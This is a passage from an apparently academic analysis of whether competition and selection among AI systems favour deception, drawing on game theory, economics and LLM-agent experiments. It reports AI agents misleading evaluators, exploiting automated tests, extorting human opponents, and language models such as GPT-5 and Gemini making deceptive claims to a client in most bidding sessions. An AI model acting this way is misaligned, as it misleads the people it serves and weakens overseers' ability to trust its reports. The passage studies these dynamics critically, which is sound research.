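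This is relevant to the dispute between Hendrycks and Boudry. As long as self-design is mostly trial and error, whoever sets the selection criteria largely determines the result. As self-design becomes more purposeful, the result depends more on what the designing systems tend to build.

### Deception that pays

Harris applies his theorem to deception by splitting fitness into two parts:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

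$f_C$ is the computing power a program earns through real capability, and $f_D$ is what it earns by misleading human evaluators. He assumes that the two evolve independently, so any reachable value of one can occur with any reachable value of the other. Under locking and bounded fitness, both then rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can add at most 8 and deception at most 2, the highest total is 10, and a population can't get close to 10 if either is well below its maximum.

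The theorem supports the step from "deception raises fitness" to "deception prevails", but it assumes that deception raises fitness. The conclusion also depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose that full deception lowers capability by 3 units, perhaps because keeping false stories consistent takes effort. Total fitness is then 7 with full deception and 8 with none, so selection favours honesty.

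As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. A program that gains nothing from impressing people is under no selection pressure to deceive them. He acknowledges that such systems could still exploit flaws in the scoring.

That seems right, but exploiting an automated test can be very similar to deceiving a person. Ofria's digital organisms, for example, evolved to evade an automated test. Although the test had no beliefs, anyone who relied on its results would have been misled. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) raises a related concern that repeatedly selecting agents on a fixed set of tasks may encourage adaptations specific to that set.

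Many services also have no objective score. A program can check whether code runs more easily than whether legal advice was candid. Even if a developer selects only on automated tests, customers still choose among the finished products, and deception can help a product win them. Objective criteria are therefore most useful for tasks like coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the result and developers can change the tests often.

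Harris is open about how much the model leaves out:

- AI systems can't communicate, form coalitions or respond strategically to one another.
- They can't adapt to human behaviour, and people can't adapt to theirs.
- A program's way of designing successors doesn't depend on what the rest of the population is doing.
- Lineages can't merge or reuse parts of earlier systems.

Because the model fixes each program's fitness, it can't represent a game with several stable outcomes, or the response that Boudry and Friederich rely on, in which developers notice a harmful trait and stop rewarding it. Merging already happens in practice, since AgentGA lets its lineages exchange material. This could save a good component from a failing lineage, but it could also spread a harmful one.

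The model also tracks expected proportions, so no lineage disappears through bad luck. This simplification is reasonable for millions of agents copying prompts, but much less reasonable for a few frontier developers, where one bankruptcy could end the most promising lineage.

### The same argument about firms and investors

Luck was central to a similar debate among economists about firms. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could predict which firms would survive without assuming that anyone made good decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An observer who knew which road had them could predict where people would still be travelling, although no traveller had shown foresight.

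But Alchian also thought that survival requires only positive profits, not the highest possible ones. A firm only has to beat its actual competitors, who may all be mediocre. Long survival doesn't prove merit either. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Likewise, a few AI agents out of millions could last for years without any trait that helped them.

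In his 1953 essay on economic method, Friedman went further and concluded that economists can treat firms *as if* they maximise their expected returns. He argued that a firm will prosper if its decisions happen to match those of a rational profit-maximiser, whatever actually drives them, and will otherwise tend to lose resources. This is close to a limit argument, because it uses what selection would eventually produce to justify an assumption about firms today.

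*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews several gaps that later work found in this reasoning. Firms that maximise expected profits pay out so much to their owners that a long enough run of losses will bankrupt them. Prices also depend on which firms are in the market, so a strategy's advantage can disappear as more firms adopt it. As a result, the process may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that anyone who justifies an assumption by appealing to a selection process should model that process instead, and the same objection applies to limit arguments about AI.

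The clearest results are about whether markets select for investors with accurate beliefs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two investors start with equal wealth. One knows the true odds and the other thinks the coin is fair, and each divides their bets between heads and tails according to their beliefs. The ratio of the accurate investor's wealth to the other's is multiplied by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ after heads and by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ after tails. The ratio typically grows about 2% per toss, so after 100 tosses the accurate investor is typically around 7.5 times as rich as the other.

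*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proved a general version for *complete* markets, in which people can trade on every possible outcome. If investors are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs survive and those whose beliefs stay wrong lose their share of the wealth. But patience can outweigh accuracy. If the accurate investor in the coin example saves 95% of their wealth each round and the other saves 98%, the accurate investor's wealth typically falls by about 1% per round relative to the other's. In another paper, Blume and Easley showed that the survival conditions from this line of work are necessary but not sufficient.

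Selection can also make a market less accurate. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that when selection favours only the most accurate investor, the market loses any benefit from errors that cancel. Suppose the true chance of heads is 60%, and two equally rich investors believe it is 50% and 70%. The market price then implies the correct 60%. But the investor who believes 50% is very slightly closer to the truth by the measure that matters for long-run wealth, and eventually owns nearly everything, which moves the price-implied chance to 50%.

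When markets are *incomplete*, even accurate and patient investors may lose. Over-optimistic investors can push the price of an asset so high that well-informed ones sensibly spend more now and save less, which shrinks their share of the wealth. Coury shows that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, however patient the investors are, and that some of these beliefs never converge on the truth.

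The comparison with AI is loose, but it suggests where competition would favour honest systems. In a complete market, an investor with false beliefs loses money to someone who can bet against them. A deceptive AI system similarly loses out if a rival can profit by exposing it, or if an insurer charges more to cover its mistakes. But when a chatbot privately tells one customer a flattering falsehood, usually nobody can do either.

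## Games with several stable outcomes, or none

A deceptive AI system is easier to expose when most other systems are honest, because customers can compare its false answers with reliable ones. If nearly every system deceives, an honest one may gain little, since nobody believes it. So the fitness of each type depends on how common it is, which Harris's model can't represent.

### One game with two stable populations

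Suppose AI agents from different firms meet in pairs to exchange information, and each agent is either honest or deceptive. The table shows what the first agent earns.

| | Other is honest | Other is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 4 | 0 |
| **Deceptive** | 3 | 2 |

Each agent earns 4 if both collaborate honestly. An agent that deceives an honest partner earns 3, and an agent that is honest with a deceptive partner earns nothing. Game theorists call this game a stag hunt.

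Let $x$ be the share of honest agents. They earn $4x$ on average, while deceptive agents earn $3x + 2(1-x) = 2 + x$. The difference is $3x - 2$, so the replicator dynamics become

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(3x-2)$$

The share of honest agents falls if it is below two thirds and rises if it is above. A population that starts at 60% honest ends up entirely deceptive, and one that starts at 70% ends up entirely honest. Both outcomes are ESSs, because a rare deceiver among honest agents earns 3 while the others earn 4, and a rare honest agent among deceivers earns 0 while the others earn 2. An outcome's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting populations that lead to it. The deceptive outcome's basin covers two thirds of the possible starting shares.

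In this game, deception raises fitness when the share of honest agents is below the threshold, but not above it. In a market that is 60% honest, deceptive agents earn 2.6 and honest ones earn 2.4. From those payoffs you could correctly predict where this market is heading, but you would be wrong about a market that is 70% honest.

The threshold also shows what a regulator could achieve. If deceiving an honest partner carries a fine of $d$, the threshold falls to

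$$x^* = \frac{2}{3+d}$$

A fine of 0.5 lowers the honest share needed for honesty to spread from two thirds to 57%, so the market that started at 60% moves towards honesty. Once the honest share passes two thirds, the regulator could drop the fine and honesty would keep spreading. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a temporary fine only delays mutual defection.

### Rare mistakes and very long waits

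A defender of the limit argument can reply that no real population stays at an equilibrium undisturbed, because agents make mistakes and try new things. Over a long enough time, an unlikely run of mistakes will push the population out of any basin. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) built a theory on this idea in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. In their model, strategies become more or less common according to their current success, but random changes can happen in any period. These changes drastically reduce the number of outcomes that survive in the long run. Peyton Young published a similar theory in the same year.

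To apply it here, suppose there are 30 agents. In each period, every agent picks whichever strategy earns more against the current population, but has a 1% chance of picking the other one by mistake. If everyone is honest, ten mistakes leave the honest share at exactly two thirds, so it takes 11 simultaneous mistakes to tip the population into deception, and 21 to tip it back. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the population spends in the deceptive state therefore approaches 100%, even though everyone would earn twice as much in the honest one.

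The theory predicts a single long-run outcome, the deceptive one, but at low error rates the wait is so long that this prediction is almost useless. The probability that at least 11 of 30 agents err at once is about $4.6 \times 10^{-15}$, so the average wait is about $2 \times 10^{14}$ periods. The table converts this into calendar time, assuming one period every ten minutes.

| Error rate | Periods to leave the honest state | In calendar time | Periods to leave the deceptive state |
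|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | 4 billion years | $8 \times 10^{34}$ |
| 5% | 9 million | 170 years | $2 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 10% | 11,000 | 78 days | $2 \times 10^{14}$ |

Either state is almost permanent at an error rate of 1%, but honesty lasts less than three months at 10%. The practical conclusion therefore depends on the error rate, which is not part of the payoffs.

The calculation also assumes that agents err independently, which is doubtful for 30 agents running on the same model. If a faulty update turned all of them deceptive once in 10,000 periods, the average wait would be about ten weeks or less at any of these error rates.

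Error rates may also differ between the two states. Suppose audits cut mistakes in the honest state to one in 10,000, while agents in the deceptive state still try honesty 1% of the time. In any period, the population is then about 24 times as likely to leave the deceptive state as the honest one, so honesty now prevails in the long run. A prediction based on rare events depends on what causes them, and we know very little about what causes them in AI agents.

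### Who meets whom

Waits can also be far shorter if agents deal mainly with a few neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the same 30 agents are arranged in a circle and each responds only to the two next to it. An agent with one honest and one deceptive neighbour sees an honest share of one half, which is below the threshold, so it deceives. If two adjacent agents err in the same period, each gives the other a reason to stay deceptive, and their outer neighbours start deceiving in the next period. The deceptive block grows by two agents per period, so all 30 are deceptive after 14 more periods.

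Each of the 30 adjacent pairs has a one in 10,000 chance of erring together in a given period, so some pair does so about once in 330 periods. At ten minutes per period, deception takes over in about two and a half days instead of 4 billion years. The true wait is even shorter because a single mistake can also spread.

Local interaction can also favour honesty. With a fine of 2, the threshold falls to 40%, so one honest neighbour is enough to make honesty the better choice, and small honest groups can spread through a deceptive population in the same way. Which behaviour spreads in this network depends on whether the threshold is above or below one half.

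AI agents could interact in either way. Agents on a large open marketplace may meet almost anyone, while agents in a supply chain may exchange messages with only a few regular partners. Long-run reasoning is more relevant to the supply chain, because the predicted outcome can occur soon.

### Honest signals that seldom evolve

Every stable state so far has been an ESS with a large basin. Research on animal signalling shows that a stable state need not be an ESS, and that an ESS need not have a large basin. The standard model is Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child is either needy or healthy and a parent can't tell which. The child may send a signal that lowers its own fitness, such as begging, and the parent then decides whether to give it food.

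A numerical example shows why it matters how much a child loses by signaling. Suppose a needy child loses 0.9 without the food, a healthy one loses 0.6, the parent loses 0.4 by giving it up, and each counts half of the other's loss as its own. The parent gains 0.45 by feeding a needy child and 0.3 by feeding a healthy one, so the gain exceeds its 0.4 loss only when the child is needy. But a healthy child also wants the food, because it gains 0.6 and counts the parent's loss as only 0.2. Healthy children are therefore deterred from bluffing only if they lose at least 0.4 by signaling, while a needy child will accept a loss of up to 0.7.

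When the cost is in this range, honest signalling is the only ESS, but that doesn't guarantee that animals will signal honestly. The population can also settle into silence, where children never signal and parents ignore signals. Silence isn't an ESS, because a parent who would respond to a signal does equally well when nobody sends one, but silence can still persist.

Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, report that when parent and child have conflicting interests, silence is more likely to evolve than honest signalling. In some cases, fewer than 20% of random starting populations reached the honest evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). In 2013, *Quanta Magazine* quoted the biologist Carl Bergstrom making the general point that finding an ESS doesn't tell you whether evolution can reach it.

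Shared interests don't fully solve the problem. In a simpler game by the philosopher David Lewis, sender and receiver both gain whenever the receiver acts correctly, and every ESS involves perfect communication. With two equally likely situations to report, almost every starting population learns to communicate perfectly. With three equally likely situations, about 5% of starting populations get stuck using signals that don't distinguish all three. Huttegger and Zollman find that perfect communication is also far from guaranteed when there are two situations and one is nine times as likely as the other.

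Signals whose cost is too low to support full honesty can still carry some information. *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman, 2010) describes a mixed state of this kind, which isn't an ESS but attracts nearby populations. Suppose the signal in the example has a cost of 0.2, and half of all children are needy. In the mixed state, every needy child signals and so do half of the healthy ones, while parents respond to a signal half the time. A signal then raises the chance that the child is needy from one half to two thirds. Parents are indifferent about responding and healthy children are indifferent about bluffing, so neither honesty nor bluffing takes over.

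This partly honest state seems to be the more common result. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated 1,000 versions of the game with random parameters, starting each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, very few starts led to fully honest signalling. When children could use either a signal that harmed them a little or one that harmed them more, partial honesty was the more likely outcome in the vast majority of versions. The model has no mutation or chance events, so it doesn't show how long either state would last if mistakes occurred.

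*Maynard Smith revisited* offers weaker evidence from artificial agents. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had reinforcement-learning agents play the game and found that most didn't learn honest signalling. Usually one agent stayed silent and the other handed over the resource anyway. But they ran cases in which the first agent was always in need or never in need, so a signal could convey little information.

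A developer's claim that its model is safe might be a signal of this sort, if outsiders struggle to check it and a false claim does the developer little harm. Going by the signalling models, such claims could stay informative but unreliable for a very long time, with customers discounting them accordingly. The limit argument is usually about whether honest or deceptive systems will win, so it leaves out this possibility.

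### Media coverage of AI developers

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines whether journalists could make such claims more reliable. It models a population of AI developers and a population of users. Developers make either unsafe products or safe ones, which cost more to make. Each user always adopts the products, never adopts them, follows a free media outlet that guesses at random, or pays for a good outlet that is right, say, 90% of the time.

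For realistic parameters, the researchers found one stable equilibrium, in which every developer is unsafe and no user adopts anything. Someone who only listed the equilibria would therefore conclude that the media can't help. But in one example, starting with half of the developers safe led to endless cycles with plenty of safe products, while starting with 45% safe led to collapse. Of 1,172,286 evenly spaced starting populations, 38.6% ended in the stable bad state.

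That percentage isn't the probability that an AI market fails, because a real market doesn't start at a random point on a grid. The same caution applies to the signalling results. Even if researchers estimate a basin from how language models actually play, they still need to know where the real population starts.

When many users follow good media, safe developers do well. Once nearly all products are safe, paying for media is a waste, so users start adopting every product. Unsafe developers then exploit them, which makes good media worth paying for again, and the cycle repeats.

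The researchers also simulated 100 users and 50 developers who sometimes change strategy at random. When these populations started in the stable bad state, they consistently escaped it and reached high levels of cooperation. The payoffs determine how many users and developers must change strategy for this to happen. Safe development gives developers a higher payoff once about 31% of users follow good media, if the rest refuse to adopt. Users get a higher payoff from following good media than from refusing once about 30% of developers are safe.

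These barriers are fairly high, but selection against the first steps is weak. In the bad state, a user who follows good media earns only 0.13 less per encounter than one who refuses everything. Under the model's imitation rule, another user who compares the two still copies the lower earner 47% of the time, so random drift can carry the population a long way. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report that their simulation results also hold with stronger selection. In a real market, though, a developer that spends heavily on safety while nobody buys may go bankrupt before drift helps it.

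The model also covers only harm to a product's users. Journalists can warn users about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but users have less reason to avoid a product whose harm falls on other people.

### Populations that never settle

The cycles in the media model resemble an older result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version with payoffs of 30 for two Tit-for-Tat players, add unconditional cooperators and suppose that Tit-for-Tat costs 0.5 per pairing, because it requires keeping track of what the other player did. The population can then go round in a circle:

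1. In a population of Tit-for-Tat players, unconditional cooperators earn 30 and the rest earn 29.5, so checking slowly dies out.
2. Once unconditional cooperators exceed about 44% of the population, defectors earn more than average and spread.
3. Among defectors, Tit-for-Tat pays once it reaches about 9% of the population. In a group of 30, that takes three players.

Always Defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But a finite population can leave it after three lucky mutations, whereas it moves away from Tit-for-Tat only slowly. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak showed in 2005 that such a population can spend nearly all of its time playing Tit-for-Tat. In that case, the only stable strategy is a poor guide to how the population usually plays.

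Whether cycles appear depends on details such as the mutation rate. Xu and Wang (2018), in *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, found that one version of the repeated game can have one stable state, two stable states or a permanent cycle, depending on its parameters. In the simulations in *Cooperation under Indirect Reciprocity and Imitative Trust*, where players rely partly on reputation, average payoffs kept swinging between the lowest and highest possible values.

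For AI systems, the first step of the cycle is the most worrying. If a long period of honest behaviour leads firms to drop their checks, as in Hendrycks's account of delegation, deceptive systems can succeed more easily. The cycle would return to honesty only if firms could restore the checks after the damage became visible.

### Strategies that win every pairing

An AI agent might do better by extorting its opponent than by cheating outright. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that these strategies let one player fix a linear relationship between both players' payoffs. An *extortion* strategy uses this to ensure that its user never earns less than the opponent.

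For example, with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can force its gain above 1 to be three times the opponent's. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and never after both defected. Over a very long game, the first player's average payoff per round is:

| | Against an extortioner | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect | Against Tit-for-Tat |
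|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 3.73 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always Cooperate** | 1.91 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Always Defect** | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The extortioner never earns less than its partner. The partner can earn more only by cooperating, and if it always cooperates, its payoff rises from 1 to 1.91 while the extortioner's rises to 3.73.

But a population of extortioners does badly, because two of them end up defecting against each other. Unconditional cooperators can invade, since they earn 1.91 there while the residents earn 1. If only these two types are present, the population settles at five ninths cooperators. A small group of Tit-for-Tat players can also invade, because they earn as much against extortioners as extortioners earn against each other, and much more when they meet other Tit-for-Tat players. Extortioners can drift into a population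 of defectors, where both types earn 1, and their presence then allows cooperators to survive, which they couldn't do among defectors alone. In 2013, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, and separately Stewart and Plotkin, found that extortion tends to fail in large evolving populations, although it can help cooperation get started.

Which strategies survive depends on how players change strategy. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) studied five strategies played on a network. When players copied neighbours, unconditional cooperation and extortion died out whatever the payoffs. When players instead chose a strategy for its payoff against their current neighbours, all five could coexist if the temptation to defect was large enough.

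Extortion fails in these populations partly because extortioners meet each other. An AI product that extorts its human customers doesn't have that problem. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against programs. When the game was long and people knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one, and more than half of the extortionate players ended up with a higher average than mutual cooperation would have given them. The evolutionary result is therefore some reassurance about agents that deal with each other, but very little about agents that deal mainly with people.

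### Games that defeat every rule for learning

Hofbauer and Sigmund showed that every reasonable process of adaptation fails in some game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that there are games in which every continuous rule for determining the players' next strategies from their current ones has starting points from which play doesn't end at a Nash equilibrium.

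The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a six-sided loop. Roughly speaking, because the loop has a hole and the space of all strategies doesn't, a continuous rule can't pull the whole space onto the loop without tearing it, just as nobody can shrink a drumskin onto its rim without making a hole. So from some starting points, the rule must fail to lead to an equilibrium.

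That game is a special case, and tiny changes to its payoffs would destroy the loop. But Milionis and colleagues also proved a version of the result for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, no such rule reliably gets within about 0.09 of equilibrium in a range of games.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance or remember earlier play, and some random rules almost certainly reach an approximate equilibrium. For any game without the special ties that produce such loops, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges. But their method first has to find the equilibria, which may be impractically slow in large games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that this difficulty is unavoidable, because a practical rule that worked in every game would imply a fast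 method for computing Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists think doesn't exist.

Even for the replicator dynamics, nobody has a complete description of where populations end up. One proposal was to draw an arrow from one combination of strategies to another whenever a single player would gain by making that switch, then look for groups of combinations that no arrow leaves. In the honest and deceptive game, the arrows lead to both players being honest or both being deceptive, which is correct. But Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, showed that these groups don't always match the long-run outcomes one to one.

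These theorems rule out the general argument that learning must lead to an equilibrium, so anyone who predicts one among competing AI systems has to say which game the systems are playing and how they adapt. The theorems don't show that the competition will be chaotic.

### What a defender of long-run reasoning can keep

Several kinds of long-run prediction still hold, and the most secure is Akin's result about strictly dominated strategies. In the honest and deceptive game, honesty isn't dominated, but it would be if deceiving an honest partner earned 5 instead of 3, because deception would then be better against both types. The threshold would also disappear. A defender of the limit argument could therefore try to show that deceiving honest partners earns more than collaborating with them, even after counting lost business and penalties.

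Some games also have a single outcome that attracts every mixed population. Suppose deception works well while it is rare and badly once everyone is on guard:

| | Other is honest | Other is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 4 | 2 |
| **Deceptive** | 5 | 1 |

Honest agents now earn $2 + 2x$ and deceptive ones $1 + 4x$, which are equal at $x = 1/2$. Any population that contains both types moves to an even split, so neither type prevails. Long-run reasoning is sound here, and the population's history doesn't affect the outcome.

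Contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as those between an attacker and a defender, are also fairly predictable. Biggar and Shames (2024), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that each such game has a unique region to which the replicator dynamic leads. The region depends only on which strategies each player prefers in each situation, so identifying it doesn't require the exact payoffs. But the region may be large, and a population may keep moving inside it forever.

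Convergence may also be common even though it isn't universal. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies randomly generated games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. No simple rule leads players to such an equilibrium in all of these games, but when there are enough players, one simple rule does so in all but a tiny fraction. This is good evidence that the impossibility theorems don't describe typical games. It doesn't show which equilibrium players reach when there are several, and it may not apply to markets for AI, which aren't randomly generated.

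A population that never settles may still have predictable averages. Under many learning rules, average play over time approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium, even if daily behaviour is cyclical or chaotic. Averages are enough for some purposes, such as estimating an insurer's total losses from small frauds, but they can mislead in safety arguments. If an average of 20% of systems are deceptive, the share could be 20% at all times, or it could be 2% for four fifths of the time and 92% for the rest. If oversight fails only when most systems are deceptive, the first population is always safe, but the second is unsafe a fifth of the time.

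## Experiments that put language-model agents under competition

The payoffs in these games are invented, so the games can't show how real language models change when they compete. A few small experiments have started to show this. The one closest to evolution in the strict sense is in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026). In its markets, agents that ran out of money disappeared, and altered copies of profitable agents replaced them.

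### A market that selects prompts

Each market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Every round, all 20 received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). In the two paid markets, agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. The other rules differed:

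- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units.
- In the token market, a wrong answer cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it wrote.
- A neutral control had no money. The researchers simply removed two agents at random each round.

An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the result to a new agent. In the control, the prompt to be rewritten could come from any agent. They ran each version ten times, with 25 rounds per run.

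The agents had no memory, received no feedback, and weren't told how payment worked. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either. So no agent could scheme to exploit the market. Behaviour could change only because some prompts outlasted others, or because the rewriting was biased in some direction.

| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
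|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The surviving prompts contained lines like "Double-check your calculations" in the accuracy market and "Silence is mandatory" in the token market.

This happened fast because the selection was extremely strong. An agent in the accuracy market breaks even only if it gets 80% of its answers right. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it loses an average of 215 units a round, so it lasts about five rounds. The typical founder in the token market did about as badly. Over 25 rounds, the accuracy market replaced roughly as many agents as it contained, and the token market about two and a half times as many. A trait with a 1% advantage would hardly have spread in that time.

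The token market also hadn't settled when the experiment stopped. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, so bankruptcies would have continued.

### Why accuracy collapsed when nobody penalised it

Accuracy fell to 10% in the token market, even though the market charged only for length. Pilgrim and colleagues explain this with *correlated traits*, which change together under selection because they share a cause. A model that works through a multiplication step by step writes more and gets more answers right. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between length and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The correlation was almost as high in the neutral control, so selection didn't create it.

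The selection term of the Price equation shows how this works. Let $t$ be the number of tokens an agent writes and $a$ its accuracy, and suppose each token lowers fitness by a fixed amount $k$, so that $f = f_0 - kt$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, a) = -k\,\mathrm{Cov}(t, a)$$

Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula for fitness, but the covariance on the right is positive, so selection pushes accuracy down anyway.

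Defenders of the limit argument don't strictly need the premise that deception raises fitness, because deception could spread as a by-product of a trait that does, such as brevity or a confident tone. For the same reason, the spread of deception wouldn't show that deception itself raises fitness. Someone who wanted to stop it would have to find out which trait the market was selecting for.

The collapse in accuracy would probably be easy to prevent here by charging for both tokens and wrong answers, which Pilgrim and colleagues didn't try. In such a market, an agent with the accuracy market's final averages would lose 373 units a round, and one with the token market's would lose 510. Neither could survive on 100 units per answer, but the accurate agent would last longer, so selection would favour accuracy over silence. However, somebody would have to check the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues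 point out that most real AI systems face costs or limits on the tokens they use, while in some domains verification is impossible or nobody does it.

The experiment measured accuracy rather than deception. An agent that submits a guess as if it were a worked answer could mislead a customer, but the experiment did not test whether anyone would believe it.

### What the control and the family trees add

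Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% under selection, but selection can't be credited with the whole rise, because accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral control, where agents lived or died at random. Sonnet 4.6 seems to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would bias mutation towards longer and more accurate answers.

This drift isn't statistically significant after correction for the paper's twelve tests ($p = 0.117$), but with only ten runs, that is weak evidence that there was no drift. We also can't subtract the control's 29 points from the accuracy market's 57 to get the effect of selection. The control replaced two agents a round and the accuracy market only 0.74 on average, so prompts in the control had been rewritten more times.

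The comparisons between final rounds are more reliable. The accuracy market ended well above the control, at 94% against 67%, and the token market ended far below it, so selection in the token market was strong enough to reverse whatever drift there was. The accuracy market's agents also wrote longer answers than the control's, at 443 tokens against 383, but that difference could easily be chance.

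Selection also removed most of the original variety. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the control, although the control replaced agents at almost the same rate. On average, 1.3 founding lineages survived in the token market, 5.1 in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the control.

When one founder takes over, the rest of its prompt can spread too, including quirks that had nothing to do with its success and may differ from run to run. The main result was consistent across runs, with no token run ending with higher accuracy or longer answers than any accuracy run. Long-run reasoning therefore looks fairly reliable here for the trait under selection and traits closely tied to it, but much less reliable for the rest of the prompt.

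### Deception in a bidding contest

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied deception directly in *Evolving Deception* and reached a much bolder conclusion, that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy when agents compete and revise their own strategies.

In the experiment, two agents bid for a contract. In one of the 50 scenarios, a clothing brand needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The junior bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the senior bidder needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Each bidder is given its own true limits. The client, played by GPT-4o, receives only the bidders' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o compares those statements with the truth and counts the deceptive claims. Two human experts checked a sample of 50 sessions and mostly agreed with both copies of GPT-4o.

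After a session, one bidder reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its strategy, while its rival does neither. The table gives the results for agents without explicit permission to deceive.

| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Sessions with deception, before → after | Turns with deception, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
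| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

The third column is the main evidence against the claim that deception *emerged*, because every model deceived in at least 84% of sessions before it had revised anything. The number of deceptive claims per session also rose only slightly, from 3.0–3.6 to 3.4–3.9. The clearest result is that these models, all from 2025, readily misrepresented themselves when asked to win a contract they weren't suited for.

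The rise in contracts won is hard to interpret because the session format may have changed. The "before" figures come from sessions in which each bidder made a single pitch. The two bidders' win rates in those sessions add up to 16% or less, so the client apparently rejected both most of the time. In longer sessions, where the bidders could answer each other, one of them always won. Even without rewriting, Kimi won 80% of its longer sessions against Qwen, compared with 2% of its single-pitch sessions. The rewriting procedure uses five-turn sessions. If Ying and colleagues also tested the rewritten agents in five-turn sessions, the longer format could account for much of the improvement.

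The last column has a similar problem. If each bidder makes only one pitch, the shares of turns and sessions with deception should be equal. For Qwen before the rewrite, they are 52% and 88%.

### Whether deception was evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues didn't test whether deception could resist invasion by rare alternatives, as an ESS must. Their experiment had no population and no selection between strategies, since the bidder kept its new strategy whether or not it worked better. They also deliberately stopped after one rewrite to separate its immediate effect from long-term drift. That is a sensible choice for studying how agents learn, but it means the experiment can't show where repeated revision leads.

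A proper test would be quite simple. Suppose the client always picks one of the two bidders, and the bidders are equally well suited on average. Two deceptive bidders then win half the contracts each. Let $q$ be the chance that an honest bidder beats a deceptive one. Honest bidders can't invade a population of deceivers if

$$q < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In that case a deceptive bidder also wins more than half its contests against honest ones, so honesty wouldn't be stable either. That win rate would therefore be enough to determine stability for these two strategies, and Ying and colleagues could have measured it by pairing honest bidders with deceptive ones.

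The closest evidence these experiments offer is a comparison of agents that revised their strategies under different advice. It covers ten scenarios and three models, and all the agents had permission to deceive. Some agents revised freely, some were advised to deceive, and others were advised not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every contract after the honesty advice, and Kimi won 90% after the deception advice.

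This comparison doesn't show how well honest bidders do, because it includes hardly any. The "honesty-guided" Gemini and Kimi averaged 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, more than the roughly 3.7 of agents that received no such advice, though the guided agents concentrated their claims in fewer turns.

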